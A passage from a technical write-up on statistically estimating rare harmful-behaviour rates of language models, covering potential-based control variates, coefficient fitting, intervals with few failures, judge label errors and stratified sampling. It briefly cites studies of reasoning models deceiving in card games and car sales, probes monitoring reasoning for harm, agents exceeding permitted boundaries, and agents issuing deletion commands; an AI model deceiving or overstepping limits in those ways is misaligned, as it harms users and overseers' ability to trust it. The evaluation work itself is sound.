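The potential estimator replaces $\psi(x_t)$ in each change with this average. The difference between Y and the potential estimator is the signal

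$$S = \sum_t \bigl[\psi(x_t) - \bar\psi(x_{t-1})\bigr]$$

Each bracket measures how far one token moved the potential above or below its expected value. The software draws the token from the same probabilities that went into the average, so the bracket averages zero whatever text came before it. The sum therefore averages zero too, even if ψ is a terrible predictor. (The probabilities have to be the ones the software really samples from, after any adjustment for temperature or removal of unlikely tokens.)

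The corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \mathrm{mean}(Y) - \beta\,\mathrm{mean}(S)$$

With β = 0 this is plain sampling, and with β = 1 it is the potential estimator. The usual formula gives the best β.

Because the mean is known exactly, the correction reduces variance even when every run has a label. A signal whose mean is estimated from those same runs would give no reduction. Potentials therefore suit evaluations where producing runs takes a lot of resources and labelling them takes few. They require next-token probabilities, so they can't be used with a service that returns only text.

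At each step, the average includes the possibility that the text ends there, so the evaluator needs Y for that shortened text. This is easy if a formula defines Y, but if a judge model labels harmful behaviour, it would have to read every truncated version of every answer. Inside S, the evaluator can instead score finished texts with a surrogate that is quick to compute, while keeping the real label for Y itself. S still has mean zero, because the argument works for any function of the text.

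### The ideal potential and a two-token example

The ideal potential ψ\* is the true probability of failure given the text so far. If it is 3% now, its average over the possible next tokens is also 3%. Every averaged change is therefore zero, so every run gives the same estimate, $\psi^*(x_0)$, and the variance is zero. But $\psi^*(x_0)$ is the failure rate for that prompt, so anyone who could compute it would not need to sample.

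In practice, the evaluator approximates ψ\*. Game-playing programs use the same kind of quantity, called a value function, and Liu and colleagues define it as the "prefix value function" in their method for choosing which partial outputs to continue.

How well an approximation works depends on how well it tracks changes in risk. Let $J_t$ be the bracket for token t and $J_t^*$ the bracket that the ideal potential would give. For a single prompt and β = 1, the variance per run is

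$$\sum_t \mathrm{E}\bigl[(J_t - J_t^*)^2\bigr]$$

There are no cross terms because each difference has mean zero given the earlier text. So the potential has to predict how much each token raises or lowers the risk, and it should not change when a token doesn't affect the risk.

With many prompts, even a perfect potential leaves the variance in failure rates between prompts, Var($p_i$), which is the part a prompt-only signal can remove. If no prompt fails more than 1% of the time, a perfect potential would remove at least 99% of the total variance.

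Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is "a" with probability 0.01. If the first token is "a", the second produces a failure with probability 0.1; otherwise, a failure is impossible. The failure rate is 0.001, and the variance of Y is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999.

The simplest potential is zero until the text is complete, so the evaluator averages over only the last step. A run that starts with "a" counts as 0.1, whether or not it fails, and every other run counts as 0. The variance is 0.1² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099, about 10% of the plain estimate's variance. With 10,000 runs, the relative standard error falls from 32% to 10%, because the estimate depends on about 100 runs that start with "a" instead of about 10 failures.

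To average over the first step as well, the evaluator needs a value of ψ after "a". The true value is 0.1. The table shows what happens with other guesses, if ψ stays at zero after every other first token:

| ψ after "a" | Variance ratio with β = 1 | Variance ratio with the best β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 159% | 42% |

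All of these estimates are unbiased, but an evaluator who overstates the risk fivefold would do better with plain counting unless they adjust the coefficient. Even with that adjustment, the result is worse than averaging over the last step alone.

The gain from averaging over the last step also depends on how much of the randomness is in that step. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.001, and failure always occurs after "a" and never otherwise. The failure rate is still 0.001, but the last step is no longer random, so averaging over it removes no variance.

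### The earlier estimator for divergences

Amini and colleagues had already used next-token averages to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two language models differ. One can estimate this divergence by sampling texts from the first model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give each text. This logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Amini and colleagues replace each term with its exact average over all possible next tokens. Re and colleagues show that the result is the potential estimator for one choice of potential.

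Amini and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts with 4,000 replies each. The standard deviation of an estimate from one reply per prompt fell from 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the variance. They also tested the older control variate, the probability ratio minus one. Its mean is also zero by construction, but with a fitted coefficient it left the standard deviation at 0.16. With a coefficient of 1, the standard deviation rose to 2.54, because the ratio is enormous for a few replies that are far more probable under the original model than the trained one.

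Amini and colleagues also claimed a proof that their estimator never has a higher variance than plain sampling. Re and colleagues give a counterexample with two-letter texts. The first model writes "ax" or "bx", each with probability 1/2. The second writes "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/4 each, and "bz" with probability 1/2. Every text the first model can write is twice as likely under the first model as under the second, so every sample gives log 2, or about 0.693, and plain sampling has zero variance.

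Averaging token by token leaves the mean at 0.693 but makes the estimate vary. The first token contributes 0.144 in every run. The second contributes nothing after "a", where both models give "x" probability 1, and log 3, or 1.099, after "b". The estimate is therefore 0.144 or 1.242, each half of the time. In the plain estimate, a low first term always came with a high second one, so their fluctuations cancelled. Averaging removes the fluctuation in the first term but not in the second, so the best β here is zero.

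Such cases seem to be uncommon. Re and colleagues tested the KL divergence and six other measures, including entropy, on eight combinations of model pair and text length. The variance fell in all 56 tests, to between 5.8% and 98.7% of the variance under plain sampling. For the KL divergence, the largest reductions came when the two models were successive versions of the same Gemma-2 model, with variance falling to between 6% and 11%. The potential estimator did worse than plain sampling on 1.5% of the prompts for the KL divergence. On those prompts, a fitted coefficient lowered the median variance ratio from 1.13 to 0.97. The method also reduced the variance of training gradients in all 135 comparisons.

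### Exact word sequences

The largest gains came from counting how often GPT-2 writes a particular sequence of words. Re and colleagues took 7,647 sequences of one to six words from English texts and generated 4,000 samples from GPT-2. Plain sampling counts the places where a sequence occurs. At every position in every sample, the potential estimator instead multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each of the sequence's tokens in turn. If the first token has a probability of 1% and the second would then have 20%, that position adds 0.002 to the count, even if the model wrote something else there.

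Computing these products takes extra model evaluations, so Re and colleagues multiply the variance ratio by L + 1, assuming that a sequence of L tokens takes L + 1 times the compute of plain sampling. They measured the variance of plain sampling on a separate set of four million samples. Across the 3,700 sequences for which they could estimate the ratio at least roughly, the median adjusted ratio was 1.24%, so half of these sequences needed no more than about an eightieth of the compute for the same precision. The median was 2.56% when they used the upper end of each confidence interval instead of the estimate.

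The gains were larger for rarer sequences. The next table covers the 2,831 sequences whose frequency Re and colleagues could measure well in another set of two million samples. A sequence's frequency is its share of all word sequences of the same length.

| Frequency of the sequence | Number of sequences | Median cost-adjusted variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 68 | 71% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 299 | 31% |
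| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 684 | 13% |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 725 | 2.8% |
| 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 701 | 0.58% |
| 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 354 | 0.15% |

In the lower half of the table, a tenfold fall in frequency reduces the ratio by a factor of four to five, whereas the ratio rises with rarity for a flag that has a fixed recall and false-positive rate. The compute needed for a given relative precision therefore grows only two to three times, compared with ten times under plain sampling. For sequences of seven or more tokens, plain sampling found no occurrences in four million samples, while the potential estimator gave an estimate for every sequence from 4,000 samples.

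The variance reduction comes from looking several tokens ahead. Re and colleagues also tried a potential that counts only completed occurrences, which averages over the last token alone. For single words, the resulting estimator's variance was between 99.3% and 99.7% of the plain estimator's, because most of the randomness in whether a word appears has usually been resolved by the time only its last token is missing.

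Some harmful behaviours can be identified by exact strings, such as the forbidden keywords and unsafe API calls (commands that a program sends to another program) that Re and colleagues mention. An evaluator estimating how often a coding agent issues one particular deletion command could use the method almost unchanged. It would give the expected number of occurrences per run. For a rare command, this number is close to the probability of at least one occurrence, unless the agent tends to repeat the command. Each variant of the command would need its own calculation.

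### Properties of the whole text

Most properties of a text do not reduce to a fixed string. Re and colleagues test an intermediate case, a property of the whole text that depends on a simple running count. They estimate the probability that a detector reports a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps to identify machine-written text. At each step, the watermarking software makes a pseudorandom half of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, more likely. The detector later counts the green tokens and reports a watermark if there are enough of them.

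The potential uses the number of green tokens so far to calculate the chance of reaching the threshold, using a binomial distribution that treats each remaining token as green with the same fixed probability. The experiment used OPT-1.3B, an older open model, with 512 prompts from news articles and 4,000 continuations per prompt at each watermark strength. The median variance ratio was 0.64, a reduction of 36%, with no additional runs of the model. Averaging over the last token alone gave a ratio of 0.973.

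The reduction was 44% when the detection probability was between 0.1% and 50%, but only about 3% when that probability was 99% or higher, where misses were the rare event. Rarity alone does not produce the large gains seen with word sequences.

The other experiment measures the readability of text from TinyStories-8M, a very small model that continues a fixed prompt for 100 tokens. A formula based on letters per word and words per sentence converts each text into a school grade level. Re and colleagues estimated the probability that this score falls in each of 80 narrow ranges. They started from an importance-sampling method by Dorman and co-authors, which generates more texts with unusual scores, and added potentials to its 6.68 million samples.

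| Potential | Median variance ratio to the importance-sampling baseline |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 |
| Forecast of the final counts | 0.87 |
| Automatic choice among the candidates | 0.88 |

With the automatic choice, the variance fell by a median of 12%, equivalent to about 0.9 million additional generations with the baseline method. Two thirds of that reduction could be obtained from the last token alone, which can determine whether a score falls within a narrow range. Re and colleagues trained and tested the potentials on separate parts of the data (cross-fitting), so that learning them would not bias the estimate.

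The learned potentials take as inputs the number of characters, words and sentences so far and the position in the text, not activations. The only internals used in the experiment are the next-token probabilities from which the averages are computed.

Importance sampling may partly explain the small gain. Even with the ideal potential, some variance would remain, because each run would give the same constant multiplied by a different importance weight. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining variance comes from these weights and how much from inaccurate potentials.

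An exact word sequence is easier to handle than the score of a whole text because the model's own probabilities give the chance that the sequence comes next. The evaluator therefore gets an excellent potential without having to learn one. The score of a whole text depends on many later choices, and the model never computes the probability of a given score. The evaluator has to predict the score from the text so far, and the accuracy of that prediction limits the variance reduction.

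### Harm judged on a complete answer

Harmfulness is usually like readability in this respect, since a judge reads the whole answer and the same harm can be worded in many ways. The ideal potential exists, and researchers have measured it for some behaviours, but this took a great deal of compute. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put four reasoning models in situations where deception is advantageous, such as a card game and a used-car sale. They cut the models' reasoning at about 1.46 million points and generated 50 continuations from each, producing 91.5 billion tokens. Even 50 continuations are far too few for rare failures, because if the true risk is 1%, all 50 will be harmless about 61% of the time.

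These measurements show where a potential would have to be accurate. The probability of deception often stayed level for many sentences and then changed abruptly. Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive runs, depending on the model, contained a sentence that raised this probability by more than 30 percentage points. The first such sentence came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. Averaging over the last token would not reduce the variance caused by these jumps.

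Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, found a similar pattern when they resampled two models' answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, using 1.77 billion tokens. The probabilities of the final answers changed slowly except at a few forking points. Pooling results from neighbouring positions worked as well as taking three to five times as many samples, so learning a potential may take less data than measuring each position separately. However, pooling did not help at the largest forks, which contribute the most variance.

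A classifier that reads partial answers is a candidate that needs less compute. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 answers from seven models, of which 3.66% were harmful. They trained five classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on only the beginnings. With the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their score on complete answers, using a measure that combines precision and recall. For four of the five, most of the improvement over reading the prompt alone came within the first 10% of the answer.

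This accuracy is encouraging, but some of it comes from distinguishing dangerous prompts from ordinary ones, or one model from another. Those distinctions don't help a potential, because S depends only on how the potential changes from token to token within a run. A useful potential has to distinguish between different continuations of the same prompt.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for correct and incorrect answers to mathematics questions. Simple text features from the first 48 tokens of two answers to the same question identified the correct one barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.515. Adding activations increased the area by 0.243 (confidence interval 0.129 to 0.365). This suggests that activations contain some of the information a potential needs, although the experiment did not concern harm.

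In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response would be harmful. Probes that combined the activations of all tokens so far reached an average area under the curve of about 0.92, against 0.72 for probes that read only the latest token. The latest-token probes would also make a very poor potential, because their output moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. These moves add noise to the extent that they depend on the random choice of token. A hundred of them could add nearly 7 to the variance per run, while the variance of Y is at most 0.25.

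False alarms are as much of a problem here as with ordinary flags. Suppose p is 0.0001, and one harmless run in a thousand contains an unlikely token that moves the potential from near zero to one half without changing the true risk. With β = 1, those jumps alone add 0.00025 to the variance per run, which is 2.5 times the variance of plain sampling. Mishra and colleagues' best classifier had 75% precision and 88% recall on complete answers, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. At p = 0.0001, it would raise more than 120 false alarms for every failure it caught.

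Potentials computed from activations also need much more compute than the ones Re and colleagues tested. Character and word counts are easy to update for every possible next token, but getting activations requires running the model on each candidate, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The evaluator could consider only the 20 most probable candidates and treat all others as leaving the potential unchanged. The mean of S would still be exactly zero. However, 20 extra evaluations at every step multiply the generation compute by about 21, so the correction would have to remove more than 95% of the variance to do better than using the same compute to generate more samples. Applying the correction only to the first five tokens of a 500-token answer adds just 20% to the compute, which lowers that threshold to about 17%.

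The first few tokens are a sensible place to start, because they often show whether a model is going to refuse. Suppose a model opens its answer to some request with "Sure" once in a thousand runs, half of those answers are harmful, and no other opening leads to harm. The evaluator can read the probability of "Sure" from the model's first set of next-token probabilities. A potential used only for the first token, with a value of one half after "Sure" and zero after anything else, would remove half of the variance. If only one in twenty of those answers were harmful, the best such potential would remove 5%.

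## Fitting the correction and reporting the estimate

The variance formulas assume that the evaluator knows the ideal coefficient β\*. But β\* depends on how the signal and the failures vary together, and the evaluator may have to estimate this from a sample with only two or three failures. With so few failures, it is also hard to put a reliable interval around the estimate, and even a tiny error rate in the labels can produce more false failures than real ones.

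### The order of the steps

The correction is free of bias only if the evaluator makes certain choices before seeing the labels, so the order matters:

1. Fix the signal, including its threshold and the layer it reads.
2. Decide how many runs to label, and draw them at random from the scored runs.
3. Set β from earlier data, or fit it by cross-fitting.
4. Compute the corrected estimate, using all scored runs for the control mean.
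5. Calculate an interval with a method that works for the number of failures in the sample.
6. Check that method by simulation, and check that the labelled runs resemble the rest of the pool.

Readers can judge the result only if the evaluator also publishes the raw counts of failures and labels, the value of β and where it came from, and the compute used to obtain the signal.

### Fitting β to a handful of failures

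For a yes/no flag, the fitted β is the failure rate among flagged runs minus the failure rate among unflagged runs. For the flag with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, β\* is 0.083 at p = 0.0001. A sample of 10,000 labelled runs contains about 11 flagged runs, of which 0.9 are failures on average. In 41% of such samples, no flagged run is a failure, and the fitted β is zero or slightly negative. One failure among 11 flagged runs gives a fitted β of 0.09, which is close to β\*. Two failures give 0.18, which is more than twice β\*, so the correction adds more noise than it removes.

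*PPI++* (2023) describes its tuned estimator as never worse than using the labels alone. That is true of large samples, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that it can fail in small ones. They derive the exact variance for an evaluator who knows the control mean and fits β on each half of the labelled runs, then applies it to the other half. If the signal and the outcome both follow a normal distribution, this helps only when

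$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n/2-2}}$$

A ρ² of 0.074, like the flag's, would pass this test with just over 30 labels. Rare yes/no outcomes are much less forgiving. For a rare failure and a rare flag, the general formula of Mani and colleagues simplifies to a variance ratio of about

$$1-\rho^2+\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times(1+\text{precision})}{np}$$

The last term is the error added by estimating β. The correction improves the estimate only if the expected number of flagged failures in the sample is at least 2 × (1 + precision), which is between two and four. For the flag in the example, reaching that threshold takes about 24,000 labels.

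The table compares a fitted coefficient with two that the evaluator sets in advance. The second flag catches only half of the failures but raises one false alarm for each failure it catches.

| Flag | Coefficient | Variance ratio with 1 expected failure | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 8.3% precision | Fitted by cross-fitting | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| | β = 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| | Half the ideal value | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
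| 50% recall, 50% precision | Fitted by cross-fitting | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| | β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Half the ideal value | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The more precise flag works better in a large sample but harms the estimate more in a small one, because its coefficient is larger and has larger errors. With β = 1, how well the correction works depends entirely on the flag, and *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) notes that the estimate can be arbitrarily worse than plain averaging.

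A fixed coefficient that is roughly right works better than a fitted one until the sample contains a fair number of failures. For a rare flag, β\* is about p × recall / s, where s is the share of runs that the flag marks. Unlabelled runs give s, and failures that the evaluator provoked on purpose give a rough recall, so only p has to be guessed. It is safer to guess low, because half the ideal coefficient keeps three quarters of the variance reduction, while double loses all of it. If p could be anywhere between 0.00005 and 0.0002, using the lower figure keeps at least 44% of the reduction.

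### Cross-fitting

Fitting β on all the labelled runs and applying it to the same runs is simpler than cross-fitting, and it tended to give smaller errors in the experiments by Mani and colleagues. It also introduces a bias, which in the version they analyse is about −precision/n for a rare flag. In the sample of 10,000 that is 8% of p, which hardly matters next to a relative standard error of 100%.

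The bigger problem is that the confidence interval can be too narrow. The fitted β is chosen to minimise the variance in this sample, so the estimated variance comes out below that of the plain count even when the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues found that 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time on protein data where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels.

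An evaluator who trains the signal itself on the labelled runs faces the same problem with many more parameters. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulates this with 200 labels. When the same labels were used to train the predictor and compute the estimate, the coverage of 95% intervals (the share that contain the true value) was 87.1%. Cross-fitting raised coverage to 94.0%. It also widened the average interval from 0.43 to 0.56, about half the 1.15 obtained from labels alone. With 400 labels, the gap in coverage was smaller, at 93.6% without cross-fitting and 95.0% with it.

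Choosing among several candidate signals requires a further split of the data. Re and colleagues divide their runs into five parts. For each part, they compare the candidates using only the other four and apply the best one to the held-out part, so no run influences the choice of signal used to correct it.

Fitting the probe and β on the evaluation sample requires enough failures in each part of the split. If a sample contains three failures and the evaluator randomly splits it in half, there is a 25% chance that all three land in the same half. The other half then has no failures to train a probe on, and its fitted β is zero. With so few failures, it is better to train the signal on a separate set and fix β in advance.

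### Intervals with few failures

The usual 95% interval is the mean of the corrected outcomes, Y − β(S − E[S]), plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if those outcomes were ordinary data. It relies on the mean being roughly normally distributed, which is not the case when the mean depends on only a few failures. The uncorrected count has the same problem. The interval "count ± 1.96 × √count" covers the true value only 80% of the time when the expected count is 3, compared with 95% when it is 20.

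Iyanda and Arief (2026) found much the same for control variates in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*. They trained classifiers to predict simulated power-grid overloads from weather and demand forecasts, and fitted β on the runs they used for the estimate. The overloads had probabilities from 0.001 down to 0.000001. With about 20 overloads per sample, the 95% intervals contained the true probability between 92% and 98% of the time. With only about two, the correction could increase the variance, and the intervals were too narrow. They advise planners to wait for about 20 overloads before deciding.

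Below that number, the safest interval is the exact binomial interval, which uses only the plain count and ignores the signal. It contains every p for which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For three failures in 30,000 runs, the upper end is 0.00029, the rate at which the chance of seeing three or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is 0.00002, the rate at which the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5%. The coverage is at least 95% for any p and any n.

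Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals for corrected estimates that hold at any sample size if the outcomes have known bounds. These intervals are wider than the usual ones, by an amount that depends on the inequality used to derive them. With a million labels, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that Y lies between 0 and 1, gives a margin of ±0.0014, or 14 times p when p is 0.0001.

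An evaluator can test any of these methods without running the model. For a yes/no flag, the sample can be summarised by three counts: flagged failures, missed failures and false alarms. When all three are rare, they follow Poisson distributions with means npr, np(1 − r) and nf, where r is the recall and f the false-positive rate. The evaluator picks plausible values of p, r and f, draws the counts 10,000 times, runs the whole procedure on each draw, including fitting β, and records how often the interval contains the chosen p. A method that works at one failure rate can break down at a lower one, so it is worth repeating the simulation for several values of p. Resampling the real data is a poor substitute, because a sample with two failures produces resamples with none about 14% of the time, and a sample with none can never produce any.

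### When no failures appear

Suppose all 10,000 labels come back harmless. Y is then constant, so its covariance with any signal is zero, and so is the fitted β. The corrected estimate and its calculated standard error are also zero.

With a fixed β, the estimated failure rate can even be negative when no failures are observed. The example flag should mark about 11 of the 10,000 runs. If it marks 15, the correction is −0.083 × (0.0015 − 0.00109), and the estimate is −0.00003. If it marks seven, the estimate is +0.00003. These estimates are nearly useless as statements about a single model, but they are unbiased over many repetitions, so someone who plans to average several evaluations should keep the negative ones.

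The evidence is still n labelled runs without a failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n labelled runs contains a failure, the evaluator should report the "rule of three" 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. For 10,000 runs the bound is 0.0003, so a true rate of 0.0001 is possible. Ruling that rate out would take 30,000 labelled runs without a failure. The correction does not tighten the bound, because it only adjusts for how many flagged runs the sample happened to contain.

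The bound also assumes that the labeller would have noticed any failure. If a judge has recall r, the bound becomes 3/(rn), so a judge that catches one failure in five raises it to 15/n. If nobody has measured the recall, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automated judges of transaction agents, describes a case in which the judge flagged nothing and concludes that only independent human labels could bound the true rate.

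### Errors in the labels

False alarms by the judge are worse than misses when failures are rare. Let r and f now be the recall and false-positive rate of the judge that supplies the labels. The rate it reports is

$$q = pr + (1-p)f$$

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.001, a model that fails once in 10,000 runs has an apparent failure rate of 0.00109, and a model that never fails has one of 0.001. An apparent rate near 0.001 therefore barely helps to tell whether p is 0.0001 or zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about moderating online content, where the overstatement depends on f/p. When f and p are both 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false.

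Solving for p gives a correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - \hat f}{\hat r - \hat f}$$

In medical terms, r is the judge's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. To estimate them, the evaluator has humans label a calibration set with $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ harmless runs, and compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. In this notation, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance as approximately

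$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

The three terms come from the judged runs, the uncertainty in f and the uncertainty in r. The r term matters little because it shrinks along with p, and with 100 known failures it adds a relative error of only about 3%. Once false alarms outnumber failures, the other two terms hardly shrink as p falls, so they become very large relative to p. The next table shows what it takes to reach a relative standard error of 10% with r = 0.9 and f = 0.001. The last column is the number of harmless runs that humans must check to keep the relative error from f alone at 10%.

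| Failure rate p | Labels with a perfect judge | Judged runs if r and f are known | Harmless runs to check for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 12,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 235,000 | 123,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 million | 13.5 million | 12.4 million |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 1.25 billion | 1.24 billion |

The number of labels needed grows tenfold from row to row with a perfect judge, but soon grows a hundredfold with an imperfect one. At p = 0.01%, using the imperfect judge would require people to check 12.4 million harmless runs, when they could count the failures themselves with a million labels. It makes more sense to have a human reread the roughly 1,090 runs the judge flags per million, although this removes only the false alarms, not the misses.

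When the correction is feasible, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration group before calculating the interval. Otherwise, if a judge made no mistakes on a small calibration set, its error rate would appear to have no uncertainty. The paper also suggests starting with a pilot of about ten human labels of each kind, then adding labels where they shorten the interval most, which for rare failures means the harmless runs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* also bases the size of its validation budgets on the harmless cases.

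The calibration set may contain a larger share of failures than the test set, as long as r and f are the same in both. The evaluator can therefore add provoked failures to it. But f can easily differ. If the harmless calibration runs are mostly borderline cases, the judge will raise more false alarms on them than on ordinary traffic, and the correction will subtract too much.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within permitted boundaries, takes a sensible approach to reporting results when the judge flags too much. Its main results are the number of violations that a program could verify, which serves as a lower bound, and the total including the judge's uncorrected verdicts. It reports the corrected rate beside them as a sensitivity analysis.

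A control variate can make label errors harder to notice. A probe trained on a judge's verdicts may learn the judge's mistakes, which raises ρ² and narrows the interval around an incorrect estimate.

### Errors that a good-looking result can hide

A signal trained on one kind of failure may miss another. Iyanda and Arief trained the same type of classifier on two different sets of 10,000 simulated days. With ordinary days, ρ² was 0.34 for overloads with a probability of 0.001, 0.05 at 0.0001 and zero for anything rarer. With days that had unusually high temperatures and demand forecasts, ρ² was between 0.60 and 0.64 at every level. Overloads are more extreme versions of hot, high-demand days, so Iyanda and Arief knew which kind of days to train on. Evaluators of language models have no such guide, so readers should ask whether the reported recall comes from natural or provoked failures.

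The scored pool may also differ from the labelled runs. If the flag marks 0.1 percentage points fewer runs in the pool than in the labelled runs, the example correction lowers the estimate by 0.083 × 0.001, or about 0.00008, which is most of p. Comparing the two flag rates would probably reveal a difference that large, since it is about three standard errors with 10,000 labels. The comparison would not reveal a problem if the pool and the labelled runs both differ from real use in the same way, as the simulated runs did in OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking.

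Choosing the signal on the evaluation data can make a useless signal look highly predictive. A linear probe on 5,000 activations has enough weights to fit the labels of 5,000 runs perfectly, even if the activations are unrelated to failure. The apparent ρ² is then 1 and the interval has zero width. Trying 50 layers and thresholds and reporting the best is a milder form of the same mistake.

Finally, a method that needs fewer samples may still need more compute. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) compare plain sampling with a method that trains a proposal for importance sampling. To estimate how often GPT-2 writes three particular words in order, an event with a probability of 0.0026, their method needed 96 samples where plain sampling needed 1,156. This was a twelvefold reduction in samples, but the method used about 59 times as much compute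 once training was included. For the rarest sequence they tried, with a probability of 0.00000125, the method reduced samples by a factor of 2,090 and compute by a factor of 35.

### Measuring accuracy for tiny probabilities

Researchers who develop estimators test them on events whose probability p they already know. They need a measure of error that works for p = 0.00001 as well as for p = 0.000000001, and the choice of measure can determine which estimator scores best.

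The obvious measure is the squared relative error, $(\hat p/p-1)^2$. It penalizes overestimates far more than underestimates. An estimate of 100p scores 9,801, but no underestimate can score more than 1. Yang and colleagues add that the average score can depend on huge overestimates that are too rare to show up in a test. An unreliable estimator may therefore look good over 100 repetitions but terrible over a million.

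They prefer the log error, $|\log_{10}(\hat p/p)|$, which counts the orders of magnitude between the estimate $\hat p$ and the true value $p$, so estimates of $10p$ and $p/10$ both score 1. They repeat each estimate many times and report the 95th percentile of the log error, which they call the quantile log error. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of $p$.

An estimate of zero has an infinite log error, so the quantile log error is infinite whenever more than 5% of the repetitions give an estimate of zero. By the rule of three, plain sampling gives a nonzero estimate 95% of the time once n reaches 3/p, and by then nearly all of its estimates are within a factor of ten. For p = 0.0026, 3/p is close to the 1,156 samples reported above. A factor of ten is a lenient target, since the relative standard error at that point is still 58%.

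The quantile log error cannot rank two estimators that both return zero too often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* offers the Shifted-Power Bregman loss for this purpose:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The integral adds up the distance from the true probability p over all values between p and the estimate, giving more weight to small probabilities. The small constant ε keeps that weight finite at zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and above 1.5 underestimates receive the larger one. With ε = 0, α = 0 gives half the ordinary squared error, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss from earlier work, which is infinite for an estimate of zero. To average over events of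 different rarity, the researchers multiply each loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$, so that a tenfold error receives about the same penalty at any p.

These are the scores for single estimates when ε is a thousandth of p:

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Log error | Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 59 | 993 |
| p/10 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 10p | 81 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
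| 100p | 9,801 | 2 | 16 | 3.6 |

The penalty for zero depends heavily on ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller raises the penalty from 59 to about 630 at α = 1.5, so a comparison that includes many zeros needs to include the value of ε. The researchers suggest setting ε to a hundredth of the smallest p in the test, divided by the largest error factor of interest.

The choice of α can change which estimator ranks higher. In the paper's tests on small language models, an estimator that tends to overestimate beat a less biased one at α = 2 but not at α = 1.5. Someone screening a model for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer α = 2, while someone deciding where to spend a limited auditing budget might prefer α = 1.5.

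No loss function can make up for an uncertain reference value. The "true" probabilities in the tests came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. A one-in-a-billion event occurs about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%.

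## Using the same signals to choose what to sample

A signal that barely reduces variance as a control variate can be very useful for choosing which runs to label. At p = 0.0001, a flag with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate cuts the variance by a factor of only 1.08 when used as a control variate on a random sample. If the evaluator instead labels flagged runs at a much higher rate than the others, the same flag cuts the variance about eightfold with the same number of labels.

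### Labelling flagged runs at a higher rate

The evaluator scores a large pool of runs and splits it into two strata, flagged and unflagged. They label a random sample of $n_1$ flagged runs and $n_0$ unflagged ones, then weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of the pool:

$$\hat p = s\,\mathrm{mean}_1(Y) + (1-s)\,\mathrm{mean}_0(Y)$$

If the pool is so large that s is practically exact, the variance is

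$$\frac{s^2\sigma_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{(1-s)^2\sigma_0^2}{n_0}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of Y within the two strata.

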